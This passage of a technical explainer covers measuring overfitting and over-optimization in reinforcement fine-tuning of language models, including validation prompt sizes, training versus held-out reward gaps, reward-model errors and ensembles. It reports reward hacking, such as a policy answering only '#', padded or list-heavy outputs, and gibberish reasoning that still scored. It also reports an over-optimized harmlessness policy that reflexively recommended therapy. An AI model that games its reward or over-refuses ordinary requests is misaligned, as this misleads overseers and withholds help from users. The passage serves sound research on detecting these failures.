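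The service also used this validation reward to decide which checkpoints to keep. With 20 responses, luck could easily determine how the checkpoints ranked. A larger set would take longer, and even this small one took 102 of the step's 732 seconds.

OpenAI is winding the platform down. It closed fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start jobs from January 6, 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended sooner, because the guide lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave that model a shutdown date of October 23, 2026.

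### How many prompts are enough

Tang and colleagues, whose bound on reward model error appeared above, also derive a limit on the error from using a finite number of prompts. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and someone could average infinitely many responses to each of n prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between that average and the true mean over all possible prompts is at most

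(1 + 2βτ) × √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

Here β is the KL coefficient and τ is the clipping threshold for the log ratio. Without a KL penalty, the first factor is 1. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the limit is about 0.30 for 20 prompts, 0.08 for 300 and 0.04 for 1,000. Including a penalty with β = 0.1 and τ = 5 would double all three limits, which is another reason to compare raw scores.

The result follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to differ from its expected value. It holds however the rewards are distributed, so it usually overstates the likely error. The standard error gives a tighter estimate when developers know how much the scores vary.

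More responses per prompt reduce only part of that variation. Scores vary because some prompts are harder than others, and because the policy gives better and worse answers to the same prompt. With K responses to each of n prompts, the variance of the overall average is

(variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

Increasing K shrinks only the second term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) considers a case where every answer is right or wrong and the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between prompts is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6. Two responses per prompt cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. In this case, 60 prompts with one response each are as informative as 20 prompts with unlimited responses.

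The table compares the worst-case limit with approximate 95% margins for this example.

| Prompts | Worst-case limit | 1 response each | 16 responses each | Unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.304 | 0.219 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| 300 | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends averaging the rewards for each prompt's responses, then computing the standard error from those averages. A common mistake is to treat 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts as 16,000 independent results, which in this example would give a margin of 0.008 instead of 0.019.

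Under Tang and colleagues' bound, if every response takes the same compute, it is best to sample one response to each of as many prompts as possible. Sampling more responses per prompt makes more sense when prompts are long and take a lot of compute to process, since the model can process each prompt once and reuse the result. It also helps when there are few prompts. AIME 2024, a competition often used as a math benchmark, has only 30 problems, and according to verl's documentation, 64 responses per problem is a common choice.

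The prompt gap is the difference between two averages, so it is noisier than either. With 1,000 training and 1,000 validation prompts, and 16 responses to each, the gap's margin of error in the same example is about 0.027, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Comparing gains usually narrows the margin, because subtracting the starting model's score removes much of the variation in prompt difficulty.

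Tang and colleagues' limit applies to validation prompts but not to the training prompts that shaped the policy. A policy that memorizes perfect answers to its 1,000 training prompts but averages 0.5 on new ones would have a training reward of 1.0. That is 0.5 above its mean on new prompts, while the formula gives a limit of only 0.04. A random sample of training prompts can still estimate the mean over the whole training set, but its margin of error applies only to that estimate, not to reward on new prompts.

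### ScaleRL's validation curve

Khatri and colleagues' design is a good model for measuring the validation curve. They held out 1,000 random prompts from a collection of about 53,000 math problems, because they planned to train on the rest several times. Every 100 steps, the policy answered each held-out prompt 16 times, and a program checked the answers. Their standard setup used 768 training responses per step, or 76,800 per 100 steps, so the 16,000 responses in each evaluation added about a fifth to the total.

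They used the results to predict how well a training recipe would do with more computing power, and to choose between recipes. They fitted the validation pass rate, which is the share of correct answers, with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used, in GPU-hours. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the pass rate at which the curve flattens out. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. B was 1.7 in the longest run, so the policy would make about 91% of its total gain by four times C_mid.

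The researchers fitted that run's curve to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unstable first 1,500, and extended it to 100,000. The later measurements closely matched the extended curve, which had a ceiling of 0.645. A power law, the usual choice for predicting pretraining performance, had a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data.

To judge whether one recipe was better than another, Khatri and colleagues repeated ScaleRL three times. The estimated ceiling varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so they adopted a margin of 0.02. The margin covers variation between training runs, which a larger validation set would not remove. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin.

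Their curve was not a test for overfitting, because they did not rescore a matching sample of training prompts. The validation prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts. In runs with smaller batches, the validation pass rate kept improving after performance on outside benchmarks had stalled.

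## What a gap between training prompts and unseen prompts shows

A gap larger than its margin of error shows that the policy scores higher on its training prompts than on the validation prompts, provided the same grader scores both sets of responses and the sampling settings match. If reward also rose more on the training prompts during training, the cause is probably overfitting to those prompts rather than an initial difference in difficulty. This comparison doesn't show whether the overfitting does any harm. Companies with reinforcement fine-tuning services similar to OpenAI's publish conflicting rules for interpreting the gap.

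### Two rules of thumb

Fireworks' *Monitor Training*, a guide to the company's training dashboard, calls the difference between the two rewards the generalization gap. The guide treats a large gap as a sign of overfitting, without giving a figure for "large", and suggests responding with fewer passes through the data or more diverse prompts.

*Evaluate your RFT model*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes validation rewards below the training rewards as normal and expected. The warning sign, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, is a training reward that rises while the validation reward falls.

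Two invented runs show how the rules can give opposite answers.

| Run | Training reward | Validation reward | Final gap | Fireworks' rule | AWS's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.30 | Overfitting | Normal |
| B | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.58, then down to 0.55 | 0.05 | Probably fine | Overfitting |

In run A, three quarters of the training gain did not carry over to new prompts. This is overfitting, but the policy still improved on new prompts, and more training might improve it further. In run B, the training and validation curves are nearly the same, but the last part of the run made the policy worse on new prompts. The gap measures how far the training reward overstates the policy's performance on new prompts. The direction of the validation curve shows whether training is still helping, by the grader's standards.

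AWS's rule is therefore closer to what a developer needs to know during a run, but it depends on detecting small declines. The 0.03 fall in run B could easily be noise if the validation set has only a few hundred prompts.

### How a policy overfits to its prompts

Suppose a policy answers a physics question correctly in 6% of attempts. It could improve by learning to take more care with cube roots, which would help with other questions too, or by memorizing the answer "12.8" for this question. Both changes earn the same reward the next time the question comes up, so the reward doesn't favor the more useful one.

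Memorizing an answer helps only if the question comes up again. In a single pass through the data, that happens only if the training set contains near-duplicates. The number of passes depends on both the number of prompts and the length of the run. At 64 prompts per step, 1,000 steps make one pass through 64,000 prompts, or 320 passes through 200. AWS advises customers to begin with 100 to 200 examples, which is sensible for checking that a grader works, but a long run on so few examples repeats each one many times.

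The reward also limits how much the policy can memorize. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, so eight graded responses to a prompt carry at most eight bits. Identifying the correct letter in a four-option multiple-choice question takes only two bits, but specifying a 300-word explanation that the policy would not otherwise have written takes far more than eight. We should therefore expect reinforcement learning to memorize short answers more readily than long ones. Supervised training does not have this limit because it supplies every word of the target answer.

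Researchers worried about this kind of overfitting before RLHF became a standard way to train language models. At the time, they often tested agents in the same environments they had trained them in. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals, Munos and Bengio, 2018) showed that agents could all earn optimal rewards in training and still perform very differently in tests. Adding randomness to the environment, a common precaution, did not reliably prevent or detect the overfitting.

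### A small gap after 15 passes

In *PIPER*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) measured training and validation reward curves on a small dataset. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write scripts that install everything a software project needs to run. They used 228 projects for training and held out 96.

Running every script during training would have been slow, so GPT-4.1 predicted the results instead. A response with no script earned −1, and a script predicted to crash earned 0. Any other script earned 1 minus 0.01 for each predicted import problem, down to a minimum of 0. The team made 15 passes through the training projects without a KL penalty. Training and validation reward both rose, and the gap between them stayed small.

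The judge's predictions could have been wrong in the same way on both sets, but the team also ran the finished scripts. The final model set up an average of 5.2 of the 96 held-out projects per run (5.4%) and 19 of all 329 projects in the benchmark. It therefore set up 13.8 of the other 233 (5.9%), all but five of which were training projects. The starting model set up 0.2% of the held-out projects and 1.0% of the rest. The gains were 5.2 points on held-out projects and 4.9 on the others, a difference far too small to mean anything with so few successes.

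This is good evidence that 15 passes over a few hundred prompts need not cause much overfitting, but it covers only a short run. At each of 45 steps, the policy generated one response to each of 64 prompts, for a total of 2,880 responses, or about 13 per project. It therefore had few chances to find what worked on any one project.

### One training question

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model, on a single question, with 1,024 responses per step.

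The question is how fast the wind must blow to exert a given pressure on a sail. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7 miles per hour, but the dataset gives 12.8. Before training, the model's answer was 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%. Training rewarded only answers that matched the dataset's, so the model learned an answer that was slightly wrong and of no use on any other question.

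Training accuracy leveled off near 100% before step 100, but the policy's average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. If the policy had only memorized the answer, its test accuracy would have stalled when its training accuracy did. With a different training question, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Training on that one question brought the average to 35.7%, compared with 17.6% for the starting model and 35.9% for a model trained on 1,209 questions.

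The policy did eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts at the sail question, its reasoning on that question turned into long passages of gibberish in several languages with the correct calculation mixed in, though its final answer still earned full reward. On test questions, its reasoning remained readable and its accuracy stayed high.

A rule based on the size of the gap would have misled the team throughout. Training accuracy was near 100% and average test accuracy never got much above a third, largely because the benchmarks are harder than the sail question. Following Fireworks' advice to reduce the number of passes would have given up the later gains. Because training accuracy could not rise any further, the gap narrowed as test accuracy improved, and it was smaller at step 1,540 than at step 100 even though the overfitting was obvious by then.

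By contrast, in the run on 1,209 questions, training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test accuracy did not improve significantly after step 1,000 and began to fall before training accuracy had leveled off. This is close to the pattern that AWS warns about, except that the test questions came from external benchmarks.

The result depends on what the model could already do, so it does not show that repetition is harmless. Wang and colleagues found that some of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format. When they rewarded the model only for varied output, and not for correct answers, its score on MATH500, one of the six benchmarks, still rose by 27.4 points. The theory of Li and colleagues does not show that repetition is harmless either, because its guarantee is weakest when there is only one prompt.

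Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the experiment with other models and tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | Before training | One selected question | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |

Training on one question was nearly enough for Qwen on math, where the model could often find a correct answer before training if sampled repeatedly. It did not help Llama on math or Qwen on logic puzzles, although the full training set helped both. So training on very few prompts can generalize well when it brings out an ability the model already has, but the same amount of repetition may teach nothing that carries over when the model has to learn something new.

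### Extra training reward that does little on new prompts

The runs on one question suggest that training makes general improvements and prompt-specific ones at the same time. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tried to pull the two apart inside the model. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards for answers that a program can check.)

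Each layer of a language model contains grids of numbers, called weight matrices, and training adds an update ΔW to each. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the update into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each pair of lists of numbers, u and v, defines one pattern, and σ gives the pattern's size. Every 10 steps, Ye and colleagues kept only the first term, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and continued training from there. Earlier work had suggested that the first term accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning.

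Ye and colleagues tried this on two models. Qwen2.5-7B learned Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, with 1,000 puzzles held out for testing. Llama-3.1-8B learned grade-school math problems. In both cases, the modified run earned clearly lower training rewards than an ordinary run, but its test accuracy was only marginally lower. The discarded terms had therefore raised the training reward without improving accuracy much on new questions. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting.

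The training rewards in this comparison are averages over each batch during training, rather than scores on a fixed sample of training prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is more convincing because it was the same with two models on two tasks.

The discarded terms contained more than memorization, since the modified models did noticeably worse on SafetyBench, a test of knowledge about safe behavior. In a related experiment, the researchers took models that other teams had trained and kept only the first term of the total update. One such model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 77.4 to 73.2 on safety and from 74.3 to 71.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Most of the other models also scored lower. The main exception improved considerably, but its training had included supervised stages as well as reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues conclude that their method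 is not a good way to improve training.

Of the two Countdown runs, the ordinary one did slightly better on new puzzles and better on safety, but it had the larger gap between training reward and test accuracy. Choosing by the gap alone would therefore favor the modified run.

### Learned preference rewards

All of these tasks have checkable answers. The math and Countdown graders checked the policy's final answer, and the judge in the software experiment imitated a test that a program could run. A reward model trained on human preferences scores whole responses, usually with no single correct answer to memorize, so these results may not apply to preference-based training.

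The closest evidence on memorization comes from *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, to suggest code that users would prefer. To test whether it had memorized its prompts, they gave it the first 50 tokens of a training prompt and checked whether its continuation very closely matched the next 50. Because code is often predictable, they excluded cases where a control model trained without those prompts produced the same continuation.

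After 70 passes, the policy had memorized fewer than 0.5% of its training prompts. The rate was highest with the weakest KL penalty. It was somewhat higher for a larger model, Gemini Pro, but stayed below 1% in every setting.

The policy also memorized little of the preference data used to train the reward model. When the team fine-tuned a model directly on a set of code examples, it memorized 17.6% of them. When they trained a reward model on the examples and then trained a policy against it, the policy memorized 0.9%. The reward model gives the policy only a score, which conveys little of the examples' text. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, produced memorization rates of 18.2% with one model and 19.5% with a larger one. On a second set of examples, which tested whether the model would reproduce private-looking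 file paths, IPO's rate was only 0.6%.

These rates measure near-verbatim recall, but a policy can overfit without it. It might learn that a bulleted list scores well on one prompt and a short paragraph on another, without being able to reproduce either prompt. This would widen the prompt gap, but Pappu and colleagues' test would not detect it.

One of their runs also shows that a policy can fail badly without memorizing anything. With a weak KL penalty, the policy ended up answering every prompt with the single character "#", which begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in one part of the reward model's training data, and every example in that part had a positive label. The team suspected that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores. If so, "#" would presumably score about as well on new prompts as on training prompts, and the prompt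 gap would be close to zero.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) studied generalization more directly. It found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar kinds of input better than models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, but gave less varied answers. The first result is encouraging, although it compares two training methods, not one policy's rewards on training and unseen prompts. Neither reward curve would show the loss of variety, since both plot average scores. Fireworks recommends reading responses late in training to check that they have not all become alike.

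Neither study reports a policy's training and validation rewards under a reward model fitted to human preferences. Based on indirect evidence, I think the reward gap between training prompts and unseen prompts is probably small in runs that make only a few passes through many prompts.

 That expectation rests on memorization rates and on tasks with checkable answers, so developers should still measure the gap in their own runs.

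### Prompts of another kind

Validation prompts usually come from the same source as the training prompts, so they can show whether what the policy learned works on similar prompts, but not how it behaves on other kinds of prompts. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that clearly illustrates this limitation.

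The researchers started with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and a set of easy multiple-choice science questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Supervised training taught the model to play two characters. Alice answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name, so the researchers could see which one the model had picked. After supervised training, the model picked each character about half the time.

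Reinforcement learning on 480 prompts with label A, with a reward for correct answers, then raised accuracy on held-out questions with label A from 0.40 to 0.63. On the same questions with label B, accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0. Only the label differed, so the model had not lost the ability to answer the questions, but it now responded as Alice regardless of the label.

Let w be the probability that the model picks Alice, and suppose that each character is right 60% of the time when it answers. Accuracy is then 0.6w with label A and 0.6(1 − w) with label B. As w goes from 0.5 to 1, accuracy with label A rises from 0.30 to 0.60, and accuracy with label B falls from 0.30 to 0. Barzdukas and colleagues saw the same rise from 0.30 to 0.60 in preliminary tests at temperature 1. Their main results use temperature 0, which exaggerates small differences between the two characters' probabilities. The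 calculation is the same whether or not a question with label A was in the training set, so the prompt gap is zero throughout.

The researchers also analyzed what happens with more than two characters. If character i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training prompts, and r̄ is the average over all characters, then the training pressure on character i is

wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Characters that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. When several are tied for best, the one that was most common at the start increases its lead. Suppose two characters both earn 0.6 and have weights of 0.5 and 0.2, while a third earns 0 and has the remaining 0.3. The average reward is 0.42, so the pressures on the first two are 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036. How either behaves on other kinds of prompts doesn't affect this process.

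Adding more kinds of training prompts helps only with the kinds that developers add. One version had six labels and 20 characters, each of which answered questions with three of the labels. Training on labels A, D and F raised accuracy on those to about 60% and cut it to 0 on B, C and E. In another version, the labels were years. Training on 2025 questions improved accuracy for 2025, and further training on 2026 questions improved it for 2026, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. A team that kept updating its training and validation prompts with the latest data would have seen good results each time and discovered the failure only when the next year's questions arrived.

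The researchers deliberately built these failures into the models, which they describe as artificial. But the failure did not depend on the labels. It also appeared when the two kinds of prompt were questions from two different benchmarks, and with models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that a validation curve can look healthy while performance collapses elsewhere, but they don't show how often that happens in ordinary training.

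*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks in math, coding, law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the areas covered by the training and fell by 3.19 points in the others. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other areas.

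Because those models differed in many ways, the team also trained three of their own from the same starting point, on 40,000 problems each. Math training helped with coding and coding training helped with math, but neither helped in fields such as law and finance. Training made only one pass through the data, so the models never practiced the same problem twice, and memorized prompts can't explain the result.

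Such losses may come from supervised training before reinforcement learning begins. On Terminal-Bench, a test of longer command-line tasks, the software-installation model of Kovrigin and colleagues solved 4 of 80 tasks, while the original model solved 8. A version trained only with reinforcement learning solved 9, and one trained only with the supervised stage solved 2, so the supervised stage probably caused the drop. The problem was already present when reinforcement learning began, and the small gap between training and unseen prompts during that stage did not reveal it.

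Developers can look for these failures by adding other kinds of validation prompts, but they need to report the results for each kind separately. If 90% of the validation questions in the two-character experiment had been labeled A and 10% labeled B, overall accuracy would have risen from 0.40 to 0.57 while accuracy on label B fell to zero.

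## Scoring the policy with a reward model trained on other preferences

Held-out prompts don't expose the grader's errors, so developers can also score the policy with a second reward model trained on different comparisons.

### Anthropic's split experiment

Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons into two halves, A and B. They trained one set of reward models on half A to supply the reward during reinforcement learning, and another set on half B for evaluation only. The policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. B models in the same seven sizes scored every policy throughout training, for 49 pairings. They ran the full set twice, once with a 52-billion-parameter A model supplying the reward for every policy and once with A models the same size as the policies.

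To compare scores from different reward models, the team subtracted each model's mean score on several thousand held-out samples. This gives the models a common zero point but not a common scale, so a reward model whose scores vary more will still show a larger gain for the same improvement.

In every case, the A and B scores agreed closely early in training and later separated, with B lower. In the team's main graph, they separate at about 150,000 training samples. Repeated prompts probably don't explain the separation. Anthropic's RLHF training used 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and 369,000 written by a language model. If the split runs used a similar pool, 150,000 samples would be about a third of one pass.

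Larger reward models were more robust. After 200,000 samples, the larger B models showed bigger score differences between weak and strong policies, which the team took as a sign that they were better at telling policies apart. A wider spread of scores overall could produce the same pattern. Better evidence is that policies trained against small A models eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

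The experiment limited responses to 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words, while the team's other runs allowed 128. The shorter limit left the policies little room for some kinds of reward hacking, such as padding, so the point of separation might have been different with longer answers.

### Held-out prompts and human raters

In an earlier run, Bai and colleagues scored a 52-billion-parameter policy's responses to held-out prompts with the same reward model used to train it. They plotted the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately, alongside the reward model's scores for the responses in its comparison data. The policy's helpfulness scores fell within the usual range for that data, but its harmlessness scores were higher than those of nearly all the compared responses. The team concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and probably under-optimized for helpfulness.

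The policy's behavior fit that diagnosis. Many policies from this period recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing a harmful request is easy to learn and earns a high score. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent answer looked like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

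This policy's scores had moved beyond the range where the reward model was based on much evidence about people's preferences. That was a warning sign, though the policy would have seemed a great success on harmlessness if judged by the validation reward alone. Developers can check for this without a second reward model or new labels.

The team also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of a later policy, and used the reward model's scores to predict their choices. The predictions were much too optimistic, but the reward model's errors explained only part of the discrepancy. On the held-out prompts, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies they were comparing. When the team scored those conversations with the reward model, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. Human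 ratings therefore isolate the reward model's errors only if people and the reward model evaluate the same responses.

Bai and colleagues attributed the reward model's remaining weakness at high scores to a lack of comparisons between good responses, so they collected new comparisons using responses from their best policies. These were harder to judge, and a reward model trained on all the data predicted only 67% of the choices, compared with 74% for responses from the original models. Even so, in a controlled test with about 44,000 comparisons in each arm, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on a mixture of old and new responses.

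### What the gap between two reward models measures

Each reward model's score can be split into three parts:

A's score = true quality + shared error + A's own error

B's score = true quality + shared error + B's own error

Subtracting B's score from A's removes the true quality and the shared error. Training pushes the policy toward responses that A overrates, so A's own error grows. B's own error has no reason to grow, because B isn't used in training. The grader gap therefore mostly measures errors specific to A, such as too much credit for a phrase that happened to appear in many preferred answers in half A but not in half B.

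Suppose raters in both halves tended to favor longer answers, and both reward models learned to add 0.5 points for every extra 100 words. Training makes the policy's answers 200 words longer and lowers their true quality by 0.2 points. Both reward models' scores rise by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 points, so the grader gap is zero even though the policy got worse.

Now suppose that A also gives 0.3 points to answers that open with a compliment, and the policy learns to open every answer with one. The gain is then 1.1 under A and still 0.8 under B, so the gap is 0.3. A developer who removes the compliments will close the gap, but the answers will still be too long.

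Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is not conclusive, because the two sets of reward models may fail in the same ways. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the A and B models had learned from the same pretraining data, so the experiment may understate reward hacking. Agreement between A and B up to 150,000 samples therefore shows only that the errors unique to A were small until then, and errors they share could have been growing from the first step.

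This result has two names in the literature. Bai and colleagues call the separation overfitting, by analogy with training and test curves in supervised learning, but they also say that the policy was over-optimized against the A model. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, presents the same graph as an example of over-optimization.

"Overfitting" describes the errors that the experiment can detect. These errors are peculiar to A because they come from its limited sample of labels, and a reward model trained on new labels from the same source doesn't repeat them. "Over-optimization" describes the effect on the policy. It also covers the length example, where new labels from the same raters would have the same fault. The two descriptions are compatible, since Lambert lists overfitting of the reward model as one possible source of over-optimization. In Anthropic's experiment,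 the reward model overfitted to its comparisons, and the policy then over-optimized that reward model.

### How a reward model overfits to its labels

A reward model's loss, the average of −log P, can keep falling on the comparisons it was trained on while rising on held-out ones. This is ordinary supervised overfitting, and developers usually stop after one pass through the data to avoid it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters for more than one pass and found that they began to overfit after one or two passes.

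Zhu and colleagues explain the problem with a case of three possible answers. The first has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. A thousand comparisons are enough to estimate the difference in reward between the first two answers well. The single comparison between the first and third has a 27% chance of favoring the third.

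Whichever answer wins, the loss on that one comparison shrinks as the difference between the two scores grows. Nothing in the data limits the difference, so with enough training the reward model becomes almost certain from one vote. The table shows this effect when the first answer wins.

| Fitted difference in score | Training loss on the single comparison | Expected loss on new comparisons of the same pair |
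|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true difference) | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.35 |

If the third answer wins and the reward model puts it 5 points ahead, the training loss is again 0.01, but the expected loss on new comparisons is 3.66. The reward model now gives its highest score to a worthless answer, and a policy trained to maximize the score will choose it. In a real dataset, almost every response is as rare as the third answer, so there are many chances for a poor response to win by luck and get a high score, and reinforcement learning searches for such responses.

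Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing, changes the labels during training. After each pass, it replaces the label of every comparison with a weighted average:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × the reward model's predicted probability

A label starts at 1 if the first response in the pair won and at 0 if it lost. The experiments with language models used β = 0.7. For a rarely seen comparison, the reward model's prediction is still close to 0.5 after the first pass, so a label of 1 becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the prediction barely changes, the next two passes bring the label to about 0.55 and then 0.51. A label of 0.51 means that the two responses are almost equally good, so training no longer pushes their scores apart. When the data contain many similar comparisons, the reward model learns from them before the labels have moved much, so it keeps what it learned.

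To test Iterative Data Smoothing, the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and had it relabel a public set of Anthropic's comparisons. Smaller reward models overfitted with ordinary training, but with Iterative Data Smoothing their loss on held-out data kept falling. The researchers then trained a policy against the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss. Although this choice excluded the most overfitted versions, the ordinary reward models still led to over-optimization within a few thousand steps, while the true reward kept rising with the smoothed ones.

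This suggests that stopping a reward model's training at the lowest validation loss is not enough to make it safe to optimize against. But the test can't show how the method handles biased raters, because the simulated raters were correct by definition. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures they studied to random variation in the labels and say that bias may also contribute. If thousands of comparisons favor longer answers, smoothing will keep that preference because so many labels support it.

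### The same gap without training a policy

In Anthropic's experiment, the policy and the reward model both affected the result, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) removed policy training. They trained two reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n selects more strongly for a high reward-model score without changing the model that writes the responses.

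The researchers generated 256 responses to each of 100 held-out prompts, used reward model A to select among them, and scored the selected responses with reward model B. The gap between the two models' scores widened as n, the number of responses to select from, increased. The result was the same when they used B to select. The policy could not have overfitted to these prompts because they were held out, so selection alone can produce a gap between the two models' scores.

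Go and colleagues also tested a more constrained reward model. A language model rates each response on 13 qualities, such as factuality, readability and relevance to the question, and a simple statistical model combines these ratings and the response's length into one score. Only 14 weights depend on the preference data, compared with about 3 billion parameters in the standard reward model. Two such models, each fitted to its own 10,000 comparisons, gave much more similar scores, even at n = 256.

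That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both versions relied on the same language model for their ratings. If that model overrated confident answers, both versions would too, and the gap would not show it. The researchers therefore used Claude 2, which had played no part in the ratings, to compare the chosen responses with randomly chosen ones. On Anthropic's data, with n = 16, Claude 2 preferred the constrained model's choice to a random one 74% of the time, and the standard model's choice 59% of the time. Both used the same 3-billion-parameter language model, so the constraint seems to have helped. On a second dataset, the figures were 58% and 56%, too close to show a difference.

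Eisenstein and colleagues show why a reward model's validation accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. They trained 25 reward models of each size, combining five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two of these models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning on the summarization task made the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses differ even more.

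### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, developers can use several of them during training instead of keeping one back for evaluation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, and in some tests they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

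The ensembles usually did better than a single reward model. With PPO, the two cautious methods prevented over-optimization when combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality. But this setup favors ensembles because the labels were flipped at random, while human raters may share the same biases.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and got more mixed results. In one best-of-n test on summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the starting model's answers 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Five reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. With reinforcement learning, however, even the more varied ensembles had errors that the policy could exploit:

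- On helpfulness prompts, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%. It was about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the source also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to get wrong.

Every reward model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so combining the scores did not prevent them. The researchers suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty about close cases, but that all the members may extrapolate in the same way when responses look very different from the training data. A held-out reward model trained on the same preferences also missed part of the problem. PaLM 2, a general language model used as an outside judge, detected more cases in which further reinforcement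 learning made the answers worse.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a 2026 paper, proves that the gains from training carry over to the true reward when the proxy is close enough to it, and uses this result to calculate how quickly averaging reward models helps. Shared errors limit how close an average can get. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this limit as an effective number of judges:

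effective judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five judges with uncorrelated errors count as five independent judges. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as only 5/3, or about 1.7, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above 2.

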